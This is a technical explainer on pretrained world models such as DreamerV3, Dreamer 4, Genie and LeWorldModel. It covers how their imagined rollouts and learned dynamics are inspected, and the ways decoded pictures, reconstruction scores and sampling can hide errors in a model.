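# Inspecting pretrained world models through imagined rollouts and learned dynamics

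## What is a pretrained world model, and which parts of it can be inspected?

A world model is a neural network that predicts what an environment will do next from what has happened so far and the action an agent takes. Developers use it in place of the environment to train agents, search for good plans, and evaluate robot policies without moving a robot. A *pretrained* world model gets most of its training from recorded video or play, before anyone gives the agent a task.

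Many people use the term more loosely than this. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus across reinforcement learning, video generation and robotics on what a world model is or what it should predict. The paper traces the idea to Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms survive by carrying "working models" of the physical world in their minds and trying out actions there first. The action input matters most to anyone training an agent. Unlike an ordinary video generator, a world model should continue a clip differently if the agent turns left instead of right.

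### States, rewards and discounting

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. If the agent is a robot with a camera in a maze, the *state* is everything that affects what happens next, including the robot's position, its heading and which doors are open. The camera provides only an *observation*, which captures part of the state. Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that one picture of a door can match many places in a maze, and each place may call for a different action. The robot therefore has to keep some internal record of what it has already passed.

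The *actions* are forward, turn left and turn right. The *reward* is a number given after each step, for example 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. The *policy* is the rule for choosing the next action. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the sum of future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, an exit 15 steps away gives a return of 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86 and an exit 17 steps away gives about 0.84, so the shorter route has the higher return. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), is roughly how many steps ahead matter, which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

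The maze has a rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. The world model's *learned dynamics* are its approximation of that rule.

### DreamerV3, step by step

The standard example is DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, ran on more than 150 tasks with one fixed configuration. Its world model has six parts:

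```
Sequence model       hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
Encoder              zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
Dynamics predictor   ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
Reward predictor     r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
Continue predictor   ĉₜ ~ p(ĉₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
Decoder              x̂ₜ ~ p(x̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
```

Here x is the camera image, a is the action, r is the reward, and c is a flag that drops to 0 when the episode ends. A hat marks a prediction. The sign ~ means the network outputs a probability distribution and the program samples from it.

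Suppose the robot has just turned left. The sequence model combines the old h, the old z and the action "turn left" into a new h, the recurrent state that is the model's memory. If the robot passed a red door ten steps ago, the door can still affect a prediction only through h.

Before the model processes the new camera image, the dynamics predictor uses h alone to produce a distribution over z, the stochastic part of the state, which describes what the model encounters at this step. This distribution, the *prior*, might assign 70% to a blank wall and 30% to a corridor. (In the real system, z is a vector of many discrete draws, none of which has a label like "corridor".) The encoder then uses both h and the image to compute a second distribution over z, the *posterior*, which in this example puts nearly all its weight on the corridor. Together, h and z form the latent state, from which the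 three remaining networks, or heads, predict the image, the reward and the continuation flag.

Training adjusts all of these parts at once. A prediction loss compares the three heads' outputs with the recorded image, reward and flag. A dynamics loss pulls the prior towards the posterior, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. A representation loss with a tenth of the weight pulls the posterior towards the prior, which makes the latent states easier to predict. These last two losses switch off once the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so some gap between the prior and the posterior is normal in a healthy model.

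An imagined rollout starts from a latent state computed from real experience and continues without images. Without images there is no posterior, so the program takes each z from the prior and feeds it back into the sequence model with the policy's next action. DreamerV3 trains its actor (the policy) and its critic (a network that estimates the return) on these rollouts, with a prediction horizon of 16 steps. Both receive only latent states. During training, the decoder forces h and z to retain information about the image, but decoded images are not passed to the policy, which is one reason a convincing image can mislead.

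DreamerV3's 16-step imagined rollouts are short compared with its effective horizon of about 333 steps (γ = 0.997). For an agent that earns a steady reward, the first 16 steps make up about 5% of the discounted return, and the critic estimates the rest. Checking the accuracy of the rollouts therefore doesn't test most of the return that the policy is trained to maximize.

### What changes in Dreamer 4

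DreamerV3 learns its world model while the agent acts in the real environment, so new experience can correct a bad prediction. Dreamer 4 doesn't get this correction because it learns from a fixed dataset. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft, with their mouse and keyboard actions logged.

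The architecture has two pieces. A tokenizer of 400 million parameters compresses each video frame into a small set of continuous vectors. It learns by reconstructing frames from which the program has blanked out a random share of patches, up to 90%, and then its weights stay frozen. The dynamics model is a transformer of 1.6 billion parameters that works on these vectors. To predict the next frame, it starts from pure noise in place of the frame's representation and removes the noise in four passes, conditioned on earlier representations and actions. In training, the program mixes the true representation z₁ with noise z₀ in a random proportion τ,

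```
z̃ = (1 − τ) z₀ + τ z₁
```

and the network learns to recover z₁. Typical diffusion models, which work on the same principle, need 64 passes or more. Dreamer 4 also receives the requested step size as an input, and this lets it take large steps without losing much quality.

The model's memory is a window of the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds of play, rather than a recurrent h, so anything that has left the window cannot influence the prediction. The model also has no prior or posterior, but an inspector can make a similar comparison between the tokenizer's representation of the real next frame and the one the transformer generates.

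Hafner and colleagues train Dreamer 4 in three phases:

1. *Pretraining.* The tokenizer learns from video, and the dynamics model then learns from tokenized video, with actions where they exist.
2. *Agent finetuning.* The developers add "agent tokens" that carry the current task, plus heads that predict the human player's actions and the reward. The other tokens cannot read the agent tokens. Otherwise the model could learn to show a tree falling because the task is to collect wood, whether or not the axe ever struck.
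3. *Imagination training.* The world model generates rollouts, the learned reward head scores them, and reinforcement learning improves the policy. Only the policy head and the value head (Dreamer 4's critic) change, while the transformer stays frozen.

Freezing the world model affects safety as well as compute. The last phase of training doesn't correct the learned dynamics, so if the model wrongly predicts that some move yields iron, the error persists throughout that phase and training encourages the policy to use the move.

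### Learning to respond to actions from video

Logged actions are scarce outside games. According to *Olaf-World* (2026), most controllable video world models depend on keyboard and mouse inputs recorded in game engines. These inputs give strong control but tie the model to one set of controls. Internet video shows what happened but usually not which action caused it. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes this as a gap between passive prediction and controllable intervention.

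One remedy is to label only some of the video with actions. Dreamer 4 replaces the missing actions with a learned placeholder. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of it on all 2,541 hours of video, with actions for only some of those hours. They scored each version on a scale where 0% matches a model trained with no actions and 100% matches one trained with all of them. With 100 hours of actions, the model reached 85% on a measure of pixel accuracy and 100% on a measure of structural similarity. With 10 hours, it reached 53% and 75%.

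The other remedy needs no action labels. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, trained a model of 11 billion parameters on 30,000 hours of video from 2D platform games, with no record of what the players pressed. A separate network, the *latent action model*, infers a stand-in for the missing action. Its encoder takes the past frames and the next one, and summarises the change between them with one of eight codes. Its decoder reconstructs the next frame from the past frames and the code. A choice among eight codes carries at most three bits, far too few to encode the whole frame, so the code is most useful when it carries what can't be predicted from the past frames, which in a platform game is often the player's action.

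The dynamics model then learns to predict the next frame from past frames and the code. After training, the developers discard the latent action model except for its table of eight codes, and a person "plays" by choosing a number from 0 to 7. Nobody knows in advance what each number does, but Bruce and colleagues found that each code kept its meaning across different images. They compare learning the codes to learning the buttons on a new controller.

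However, this training objective doesn't require a code to represent an action. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a gripper pushing a block while the camera pans and a windmill turns in the background. The agent causes only the push, but the code can capture all three movements and still reproduce the clip very well. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the codes give control. A limited amount of real action data helps considerably.

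Messier footage makes this harder. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026), the video clips did not share a common body, and the latent actions mainly represented changes at particular places relative to the camera. With a small controller translating known actions into latent ones, the model still planned about as well as baselines trained with real action labels.

The number of actions a model accepts can also limit how it can be tested. Genie 3, a later model in the same line, generates very diverse scenes, but according to Hafner and colleagues in 2025, it accepted only camera movements and one generic "interact" button, which was too few actions for them to test it on Minecraft tasks.

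### Models without a decoder

The models described so far can all produce images. Another family does not, because training on pixels has a weakness. Murphy explains that a model with limited capacity may use it on the background, because getting the background right lowers the pixel error more than getting a small moving object right, even when only the object matters for control. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a field of grass, where a pixel objective trains the model to predict the position of every blade, even though those positions are unpredictable and a robot does not need them.

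A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the next *embedding* instead, meaning the vector that the encoder will compute from the next image. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, present a compact version with 15 million parameters:

```
zₜ = enc(oₜ)        ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ)
loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)
```

The first term of the loss has a trivial solution. If the encoder maps every image to the same vector, every prediction is perfect but the model is useless. The second term, SIGReg, prevents this failure, which is called collapse. It projects the embeddings onto 1,024 random directions and penalises any departure from a bell curve along each one, which keeps the embeddings spread out.

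LeWorldModel has no reward head either. For planning, the user supplies a picture of the goal, the encoder turns it into an embedding, and a search procedure looks for the action sequence whose final predicted embedding is nearest to the goal's. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) uses the same design to plan over a robot's skills, and its planner also compares only embeddings.

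The approach also suits pretraining on video without action labels. Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then froze it and trained a new action-conditioned predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. They used the resulting model to make robot arms pick up and place objects in two laboratories, without training it on data from either one.

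*From Generation to Simulation* (2026) notes that a JEPA gives no readable pixel output, which makes it harder to inspect. The line between the two families is not sharp, though. In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) removed the reconstruction loss from DreamerV3 and had the model predict the next image's embedding instead. On Crafter, a lightweight game similar to Minecraft, Dreamer-CDP scored 16.2% against DreamerV3's 14.5%, a difference within the noise over seven runs (its cumulative reward was somewhat lower, 9.8 against 11.7). A result from one game hardly settles whether agents need reconstruction in general. To get images anyway, Hauri and Zenke trained a separate decoder and blocked its gradients so that it could not alter the world model. Anyone can do the same with a JEPA, but the decoder is an extra network with errors of its own, so a blurry object in its output may mean that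 the latent state lost the object or that the decoder is poor.

In this dispute, the Shanghai team takes the sensible position that pixel accuracy should not be the final aim of a world model, but that reconstruction is useful for tracing what information the compression discarded.

### The four things an inspector can examine

**Decoded observations** are the easiest part to look at, but they are only indirect evidence of the model's state and dynamics. A model can decode a usable state badly, or produce realistic video from dynamics that are unsuitable for control.

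**Predicted rewards and endings** are plain numbers, easy to check against a log, and they act on the policy directly. DreamerV3 computes its training target by working backwards along the rollout:

```
Rₜ = rₜ + γ cₜ ((1 − λ) vₜ + λ Rₜ₊₁)
```

where v is the critic's estimate and λ sets how far the target relies on it. The continuation flag c multiplies everything that comes later. If the model fails to predict that a fall ends the episode, the imagined agent goes on collecting rewards after the real one would have stopped.

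Inspecting **latent states** requires other tools, such as the distance between prior and posterior, or a probe. A probe is a small network trained to predict a known quantity, like an object's position, from the latent vector.

Inspecting **the response to changed actions** requires an intervention, in which the inspector keeps the starting point, swaps the action and looks at what changes. Bruce and colleagues measured this for Genie by generating each clip twice, once with the latent actions inferred from the real video and once with random ones, and calculating how much further the random version is from the real frames. A large gap shows that the actions have an effect, but not that the effect is correct.

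Not every system offers all four:

| System | Decoded observations | Rewards and endings | Latent states | Actions to vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Yes, decoder trained with the model | Both, as heads of the model | h and z | The task's own controls |
| Dreamer 4 | Yes, through the frozen tokenizer | Reward head, added in finetuning | Tokenizer vectors, transformer activations | Mouse and keyboard |
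| Genie | Yes, through the tokenizer | None | Discrete video tokens | Eight latent codes |
| LeWorldModel | None built in | None; distance to a goal embedding | One embedding per frame | Logged actions |

### Errors of the model and errors of the policy

When an agent trained in a world model misbehaves, the fault may lie in the world model or the agent. Suppose the maze robot drives into a locked door. If the world model predicted that the door would open, the policy's action was reasonable given that false prediction. If the model correctly predicted that the door would stay shut, the fault lies in the policy, or in the critic that overvalued the move. The inspector can distinguish these cases by feeding the robot's actual actions into the model from the same starting point and comparing the rollout with what happened. The inspector also needs to compare the predicted and actual rewards,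 because a model can predict every movement correctly and still get the reward wrong.

A success rate cannot separate the world model's errors from the policy's. Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in 0.7% of its hour-long Minecraft episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%. Hafner and colleagues report two model errors, a short memory and imprecise predictions of the inventory's contents. They also compared the agent before and after imagination training, which kept the dynamics network frozen. After training, the policy succeeded more often, with the largest gains on the hardest items, so at least some of the earlier failures came from the policy.

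## How are imagined rollouts made visible, and what can the pictures hide?

Nobody can read a latent vector by eye. To look at an imagined rollout, developers pass each latent state through the decoder and watch the result as video. The standard version is an open-loop prediction, driven by recorded actions so that there is a true video to compare it with. Hafner and colleagues did this for DreamerV3 in a first-person 3D maze and with a four-legged robot. The procedure goes like this:

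1. Take a recorded episode, with its images and actions, that the model did not train on.
2. Run the encoder and the sequence model over the first few images (five, in the DreamerV3 examples). This produces a latent state based on real observations.
3. Stop supplying images, and roll the model forward from the prior under the recorded actions.
4. Decode each h and z into an image. DreamerV3 continued for 45 frames.
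5. Put the decoded frames in a row under the true ones and look for the first step where the two rows differ. Everything after that step builds on the error.

In the notation of the previous section:

```
h, z = state after encoding x₁ … x₅
for t = 6 … 50:
    h  = f(h, z, aₜ₋₁)
    z  ~ p(z | h)          the prior, with no image
    x̂ₜ = decode(h, z)      compare with xₜ
```

The actions have to be the recorded ones because real footage exists only for actions that someone actually took. For Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues also decoded the sequences that the policy imagined while it was training. Those pictures show what the policy learned from, but the policy chose its own actions, so there is no true video to check them against. (The same is true when a person takes the controls and plays inside the model.)

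Scores can replace visual inspection when there are many clips. Dreamer 4's developers gave the model 320 frames of held-out video as context, generated the next 16 frames, and scored them with two standard measures. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the average squared pixel error on a logarithmic scale. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images.

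### Why reconstruction is a much weaker test

A one-line change, taking z from the encoder's posterior, q(z | h, xₜ), instead of the prior, invalidates the test because the model then receives each frame just before decoding it. The output can look very good even if the learned dynamics are useless, since each new frame corrects errors in the last prediction. In Dreamer 4, reconstruction doesn't test the dynamics at all, because it uses only the tokenizer and not the transformer that predicts the future.

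Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, measured how much a reconstruction test can miss. They took LeWorldModel, the small decoder-free model, and trained a decoder D to turn its embeddings into physical quantities such as positions and angles rather than pixels. They fitted D on embeddings of real images only, froze it, and applied it in two ways:

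```
E_repr   = error of D(enc(oₜ₊₁))       the encoder has seen the frame
E_pred   = error of D(pred(zₜ, aₜ))    the predictor has guessed it
E_excess = E_pred − E_repr
```

E_repr tests reconstruction in physical units. In TwoRoom, a 2D task where an agent walks through a doorway, E_excess made up essentially all of E_pred after just one predicted step, so a developer who looked only at reconstructions would have missed nearly all of the model's error.

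### How errors compound

Suppose the model has a 1% chance at each step of losing an object, such as a key on the floor of the maze, and a lost object never comes back. The key survives a 15-step rollout with probability 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86 and a 150-step rollout with probability 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22. So a model that looks good in short clips can lose the key in most long ones.

Short clips are also weak evidence about how often a model loses the key. Twenty clean clips of 15 steps add up to 300 steps without losing the key, but a model with a 1% chance of losing it at each step would produce such a run about 5% of the time. That model would lose the key in 78% of its 150-step rollouts, and the twenty clips only just rule it out.

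The example favors the model because it keeps the rate constant. In a real rollout, each wrong state becomes the input to the next prediction, and the model has had little or no training on states that are wrong in that way. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) tracked how this error spreads in a frozen world model whose latent state is a grid of 196 tokens, one for each patch of the image. In two navigation environments, the most suspicious fifth of the tokens accounted for roughly a third of the total error in single-step predictions, but over 80% late in free-running rollouts.

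The error thus grows in a few places instead of spreading across the whole frame. A long rollout is therefore harder to judge by its general appearance, since most of the picture may still be right. Averaging the error over the whole image will also understate a large mistake about one object.

Developers can slow the build-up of errors. Dreamer 4 generates each frame from slightly noised versions of the earlier ones, which makes it less sensitive to small flaws in its own output. Its network also predicts the clean representation of the next frame directly, whereas such models more usually predict the direction from noise to data. Hafner and colleagues found that the usual target trains the network to produce fine, rapidly varying outputs whose subtle errors accumulate when the model generates a long video frame by frame. Switching the prediction target barely changed a standard measure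 of video quality on which lower is better (from 329 to 326). Computing the loss on the clean representations as well reduced it to 151.

### Small objects that the pixel loss neglects

Leaving a small object out of an image can add very little to a pixel loss, even when the task depends on that object. If a ball covers 25 pixels of a 64 by 64 image and differs from the background by half the brightness range, leaving it out gives a mean squared error of 0.25 × 25/4096 ≈ 0.0015. Making every pixel too bright by about 4% of the range gives the same error. A viewer would hardly notice the extra brightness, but the missing ball makes a ball-catching task impossible.

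*Dreaming* (2020) called this problem *object vanishing* and compared the original Dreamer with a version trained without a decoder. The decoder-free version did better on manipulation tasks with small key objects and at swinging up a pole, where Dreamer tended to lose the thin pole. On manipulation tasks with larger key objects, the two did not differ significantly. One would expect this pattern if vanishing objects caused the difference in performance.

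Removing the decoder doesn't solve the problem, though. In the same paper, Dreamer with a plain contrastive loss, which trains the model to tell matching states from non-matching ones, did worse than ordinary Dreamer on most tasks. In a running task, the model lost the checkered pattern on the floor, which the agent needs to judge its speed.

Busy backgrounds make the problem worse. *DreamingV2* (2022) lists shadows and unfamiliar, irrelevant objects among the things that disturb decoder-based models. *MuDreamer* (2024) gives the example of Cup Catch, where DreamerV3 can fail to perceive a small ball when there are visual distractions. To study this, the paper replaced the backgrounds of control tasks with real driving videos. Its reconstruction-free agent reached a mean score of 517.0, compared with 445.2 for DreamerPro and 372.8 for TPC. Those two earlier agents don't use reconstruction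 either, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing it. Hauri and Zenke report that MuDreamer beat Dreamer on natural backgrounds, but on Crafter they measured a score of 7.3% for MuDreamer, about half of DreamerV3's.

An inspector who knows to look for the ball can see that it is missing from a decoded rollout, but its absence is much less likely to show in PSNR or SSIM scores. For small objects, it makes sense to score a crop around the object as well as the whole frame.

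### Decoding states that no image has informed

DreamerV3's decoder trains on posterior states, which the encoder has just updated with a real image. In an imagined rollout, the decoder receives prior states instead, and after 40 steps these can be very different from anything it trained on. A bad frame at step 40 might therefore come from a wrong latent state, or from a decoder that fails on states unlike its training data.

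Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, compared two ways of training world models on a simple system, the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, whose state they represented as 64 numbers along a line. In the standard version, they trained the decoder only on latent states at most one predicted step away from a real observation. In the other version, which had the same number of parameters, they also decoded long free-running rollouts during training and penalised the errors.

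They then measured how long each model ran before its normalised error reached 0.5. The standard model lasted 3.87 time units (about 39 steps) and the modified one 6.97. The modified model lasted longer in all ten preregistered configurations.

The extra penalty also trains the encoder and the dynamics, so this result alone doesn't show that the decoder was at fault. Shah and Shrestha therefore compared the two models at points where their latent states had drifted equally far from the correct ones. They scaled the distance so that 1 is the typical gap between two unrelated states. At a distance of 0.3, the standard model's decoded error was 0.38 and the modified model's was 0.28. At 0.4, the errors were 0.52 and 0.47. The standard decoder thus handled drifted states worse. The modified model's latent states also drifted somewhat less, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects'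 contributions to the gain.

By the end of the test window, the distance was close to 1 for both models. At a distance of 1, a latent state is no closer to the true state than one picked from another moment, but the decoder still produces an output for it.

How far this applies to Dreamer is unknown, because the experiment covers one equation and no images. DreamerV3 also trains its prior and posterior to be close to each other, which should reduce the mismatch, but only for states one step away from a real observation. Shah and Shrestha write that the developers of PlaNet, Dreamer's predecessor, considered decoding rollouts during training but judged that it took too much computation for images, and the later Dreamer papers don't return to the idea.

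### One future out of many

Because DreamerV3 samples z, a decoded rollout is one draw from a distribution of possible futures. In the maze robot example, with a 70% chance of a wall and a 30% chance of a corridor, most videos will show the wall. The policy trains on many rollouts, including some with the corridor, so it may learn to head for a corridor that the inspector never saw.

If a false event appears in 5% of rollouts, an inspector who watches one video has a 95% chance of missing it, and one who watches 20 still has a 36% chance. An inspector would need to watch 59 videos to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. These figures follow from how sampling works, not from an experiment that measures what inspectors miss.

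Reducing the randomness makes the pictures easier to compare but doesn't help with this problem. In *When in Doubt, Think Slow*, Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues (2024) replaced the sampled z for the agent's current state with the most probable one to compare DreamerV3 agents without the noise. But a video decoded from the most probable z at every step would never show the corridor.

Sampling causes a different problem when the real environment is random. If a monster can turn left or right and the recorded one turned left, an imagined monster that turns right isn't wrong, but it still counts as an error in a comparison with the real video. A fair evaluation has to check whether the real outcome appears among the samples about as often as it should.

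LeWorldModel's predictor outputs a single embedding rather than sampling from the possible outcomes. It trains on squared error, which is lowest at the average of those outcomes' embeddings. If a monster is equally likely to go left or right, the best output under this loss lies between the two embeddings, and a decoder may turn it into a blurred image or a scene that matches neither outcome.

### Rewards that the picture does not explain

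DreamerV3's reward head uses the latent state, not the decoded image, so two latent states could decode to nearly the same picture and still get different predicted rewards. Dreamer 4 separates reward prediction from the picture more strictly, because its reward head uses the agent tokens, and nothing computed in those tokens can affect the picture.

The idea that a reward head may respond to something invisible is inferred from these facts about the architecture, and none of the experiments in this section tests it directly. One result from Hauri and Zenke makes it more plausible. When they stopped the reward predictor from shaping Dreamer-CDP's latent states, the agent's Crafter score fell from 16.2% to 12.7%. The reward signal evidently adds something useful to the latent state that the other training losses don't, and a decoder wouldn't necessarily show it.

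As an easy precaution, an inspector can print the predicted reward and continuation flag under every decoded frame, and stop wherever the reward jumps with no visible cause.

### Plausible pictures of wrong states

An imagined rollout can also go wrong without any visible flaw. Alrasheed and colleagues call this *latent hallucination*, which they define as predicting a state that has negligible probability under the true dynamics. Such a state may be unreachable by any action, as when the agent passes through a wall, or reachable only by an action other than the one the agent took.

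Their example comes from PointMaze, in which an agent moves through a maze seen from above. The decoded rollout and the true video agree at first, but by step 17 the imagined agent has drifted to a part of the maze that the real one never visits. The picture is still a plausible view of the maze, and the latent vector is statistically ordinary. Only a comparison with the true video reveals the error, and there is no true video during planning or imagination training.

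In this case, the imagined agent has reached a real place by an impossible route. A stronger worry is that the decoder may draw a tidy picture from a latent state that corresponds to no possible scene. This seems likely in principle, because a decoder is trained to draw only real frames. The closest thing to evidence comes from decoders that researchers attached to already trained models.

### Decoders added after training

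For models such as LeWorldModel and Dreamer-CDP, the pictures come from a separate decoder that cannot alter the world model. Developers train it on pairs of real images and their latent states, then apply it to imagined states.

The picture may show what the added decoder has learned rather than what the latent state contains, because the decoder has its own parameters and was trained on the same environment. If the walls of a maze never move, the decoder can memorise them and draw them correctly even if the latent state contains nothing about walls. The quality of the picture also depends on how long the decoder was trained. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) trains such a decoder on frozen LeWorldModel embeddings and shows how its reconstructions of single held-out frames from two environments change during training. The reconstructions become more accurate,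 although the world model doesn't change.

*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) includes a case where the decoder seems to have introduced an artifact. The researchers trained a decoder on their frozen model, gave the model three real frames as context, and decoded the next five imagined frames under the true actions. In PushT, where a small pusher slides a T-shaped block into position, the block appeared in the right place but its rotation was blurred. The blur also appeared in the context frames, so the predictor can't be its only cause. Irrelevant objects in the scene almost completely disappeared from the imagined frames.

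In the decoded images of a robot lifting task, the irrelevant blocks were either missing or in the wrong place. The paper attributes the misplaced blocks to hallucination by the decoder. Its probe results fit this explanation, since they suggest that the latent state keeps little information about such objects. If so, the decoder had learned that these scenes usually contain an extra block and drew one somewhere. However, this explanation is an interpretation of a few pictures, and a predictor that moved the block to the wrong place could produce the same image.

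### Separating the decoder's errors from the model's

The simplest check on an added decoder is to measure how much it uses the latent state. In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) trained decoders for LeWorldModel in two environments and compared each with a baseline that ignores the latent state and always outputs the average image. In TwoRooms, a doorway task like TwoRoom, the baseline's squared error was 324 times the trained decoder's. In PushT it was 7.1 times the decoder's at first and only 3.7 times on fresh frames. They conclude that the PushT decoder is good enough to locate the block and the pusher, but that blur in its pictures is not evidence about the world model.

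Bansal and colleagues then show each rollout in three rows. The top row has the true frames, the middle row has the same frames encoded and decoded without prediction, and the bottom row has the decoded imagined frames. They attribute any difference between the top two rows to the decoder, and any further difference in the bottom row to the world model.

In the TwoRooms example, the middle row matches the top one throughout. The imagined agent moves correctly for the first block of actions and then stalls against the dividing wall, while the real agent walks through the doorway. The error in the latent state jumps from 0.101 to 1.85 or more, although the later blocks are incomplete, so their errors aren't strictly comparable with the first. The paper's explanation is that a smooth predictor crosses walls when it should not. This doesn't fit the picture well, because the imagined agent is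 the one that gets stuck. The picture shows that the prediction failed at the wall, but it doesn't show why.

In PushT, the latent error grows gradually from 0.009 to 0.074 over the five blocks, and the imagined block stays close to the real one.

The three rows are a real improvement on two, but they don't divide the blame as cleanly as Bansal and colleagues suggest. A difference between the top two rows can come from the encoder, if it discarded the information before the decoder had a chance to draw it. And the bottom row can look wrong because the decoder is handling unfamiliar states badly, as in Shah and Shrestha's experiment. Comparing the latent vectors without decoding them avoids the second problem:

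| Comparison | What can cause a difference |
|---|---|
| True frame and re-encoded frame | Information that the encoder discarded, or a poor decoder |
| Re-encoded frame and imagined frame | Wrong dynamics, or a decoder that fails on unfamiliar states |
| Encoded latent and imagined latent, not decoded | Wrong dynamics, measured in units without a physical meaning |

Cheung and He used the last comparison to check their own decoder. Across 15 checkpoints of a model trained on PushT, the decoded excess error and the undecoded distance had a correlation of 0.85, which suggests that the decoder ranked the checkpoints fairly. For individual predictions within a model, the correlation was 0.012. A decoder can therefore be useful for comparing models on average and still show almost nothing about how far off a single latent state is. An image decoder may behave differently from theirs, which outputs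 positions and angles, but the result is a reason not to read much into a single striking frame.

Their measurements also show when a decoder can't be used to answer the question. On OGBench-Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, the predictions were worse than assuming that everything keeps moving at its current velocity. Yet E_excess was only 0.3% of E_pred, a ratio that could also come from a nearly perfect predictor. It was this low because the encoder and decoder together lost so much about the scene that the predictor added very little to the total error.

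A high image score can also hide errors in the learned dynamics. *Mind the Gap* (2026) added a decoder to a version of LeWorldModel that plans in long steps, to find out why it was failing at control. Images decoded from predicted latent states reached an SSIM of 0.98. The paper takes this as a sign that the failures came from planning, such as a poor choice of intermediate goals, and not from latent states that lacked visual information. The score is reasonable evidence against a complete loss of information, which the test was meant to detect. But in a scene where most pixels never change, a prediction can score 0.98 with the one movable object in the wrong position.

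More accurate pictures don't reliably go with better behaviour. Benfeghoul and colleagues adjusted DreamerV3's latent state just before each action, using several objectives, and measured both reconstruction accuracy and task scores. In the Atari game Alien, the objective with the highest task score almost always made the reconstructions less accurate.

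## Does the generated world respond correctly to actions?

Open-loop prediction tests the model only on the actions in the recording. A policy in training will take other actions, and the recording may contain almost no information about whether the model predicts their effects correctly.

Suppose the maze robot's training data come from a human driver who goes through an open door 99 times out of 100 and turns away once. A world model that ignored the action and always showed the robot going through would be right 99% of the time. An action-blind model of this kind learns an average over the actions in the data:

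```
p(next | state) = Σₐ p(a | state) · p(next | state, a)
```

If one action has nearly all the probability, this average is nearly identical to the correct prediction for that action. A model's average gain from using the action is at most the entropy of the action given the state, which is 0.08 bits per door for this driver. If the driver never turns away, the gain is zero and the data contain no examples of turning away at a door, so the model can only generalise from turns made elsewhere. Held-out recordings don't help if they come from the same driver.

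Minecraft players' actions vary more than this driver's, so recordings of them carry some information. Hafner and colleagues used such recordings to test whether Dreamer 4 responds correctly to actions in regions where it was trained on video alone. They trained a version on video from the whole game but supplied actions only for the Overworld, the game's ordinary landscape of forests, deserts and oceans. They then tested it in the Nether and the End, which have different textures, blocks and items. On the same 0–100% scale as in their test with few action labels, it reached 76% for PSNR and 80% for SSIM.

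That is good evidence that the learned meaning of the controls isn't tied to one kind of landscape. But the test used actions that players had chosen. These scores also probably depend much more on camera movement than on rarer actions such as placing a block, because turning the camera changes nearly every pixel.

Recordings can also contain too many successes. A world model trained mostly on clips of players finding iron may predict iron too often, whatever the player does. When Hafner and colleagues turned Dreamer 4 into an agent, half of its training clips showed a player completing one of the tasks. They trained the policy on those clips but applied the dynamics loss only to clips drawn uniformly from the dataset, "to avoid optimistic generations".

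Interactive tests fill part of this gap. In a closed-loop rollout, a person can try actions that no recording contains. There is then no true video to compare against, so the person has to judge the result from what they know about how the environment works.

### A person plays inside Dreamer 4

Hafner and colleagues had a human player attempt 16 Minecraft tasks inside the world model, including digging a pit, building a wall, chopping down a tree, placing and riding a boat, using crafting benches and furnaces, and looking away from objects and back again. The player received a description of each task. The model started from a single image and generated every later frame in response to the player's mouse and keyboard input.

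The player attempted the same tasks in three other Minecraft world models: Lucid-v1 and two sizes of Decart and Etched's Oasis. The comparison could not include a fourth model, MineWorld.

| Model | Parameters | Memory | Frames per second on one GPU | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 4 | 2 billion | 9.6 s | 21 | 14 of 16 |
| Oasis (large) | Unknown | 1.6 s | About 5 (estimate) | 5 of 16 |
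| Oasis (small) | 500 million | 1.6 s | 20 | 0 of 16 |
| Lucid-v1 | 1.1 billion | 1.0 s | 44 | 0 of 16 |
| MineWorld | 1.2 billion | 0.8 s | 2 | Not tested |

Speed matters because Minecraft updates 20 times a second and the tasks take many hundreds of actions. The large Oasis model reaches a playable speed online by running on several GPUs. MineWorld generates only two frames a second, even with a decoding method that needs the actions in advance, so a player can't react to what appears on the screen.

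The models failed in different ways. In Lucid-v1, the picture stopped making sense or the player's actions had no effect. In the large Oasis, the player could place torches, fill a window with glass panes and open a door. But when the player tried to build, the model generated large structures that the player had not built after only a few blocks were placed. Hafner and colleagues call this "autocompletion" and attribute it to the model having learned the game's mechanics poorly.

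The illustrated example is a wall of planks, three blocks wide and three high. In Dreamer 4, the player built the wall in the correct shape. In the earlier models, the picture deteriorated, the item in the player's hand changed, and unrequested structures appeared.

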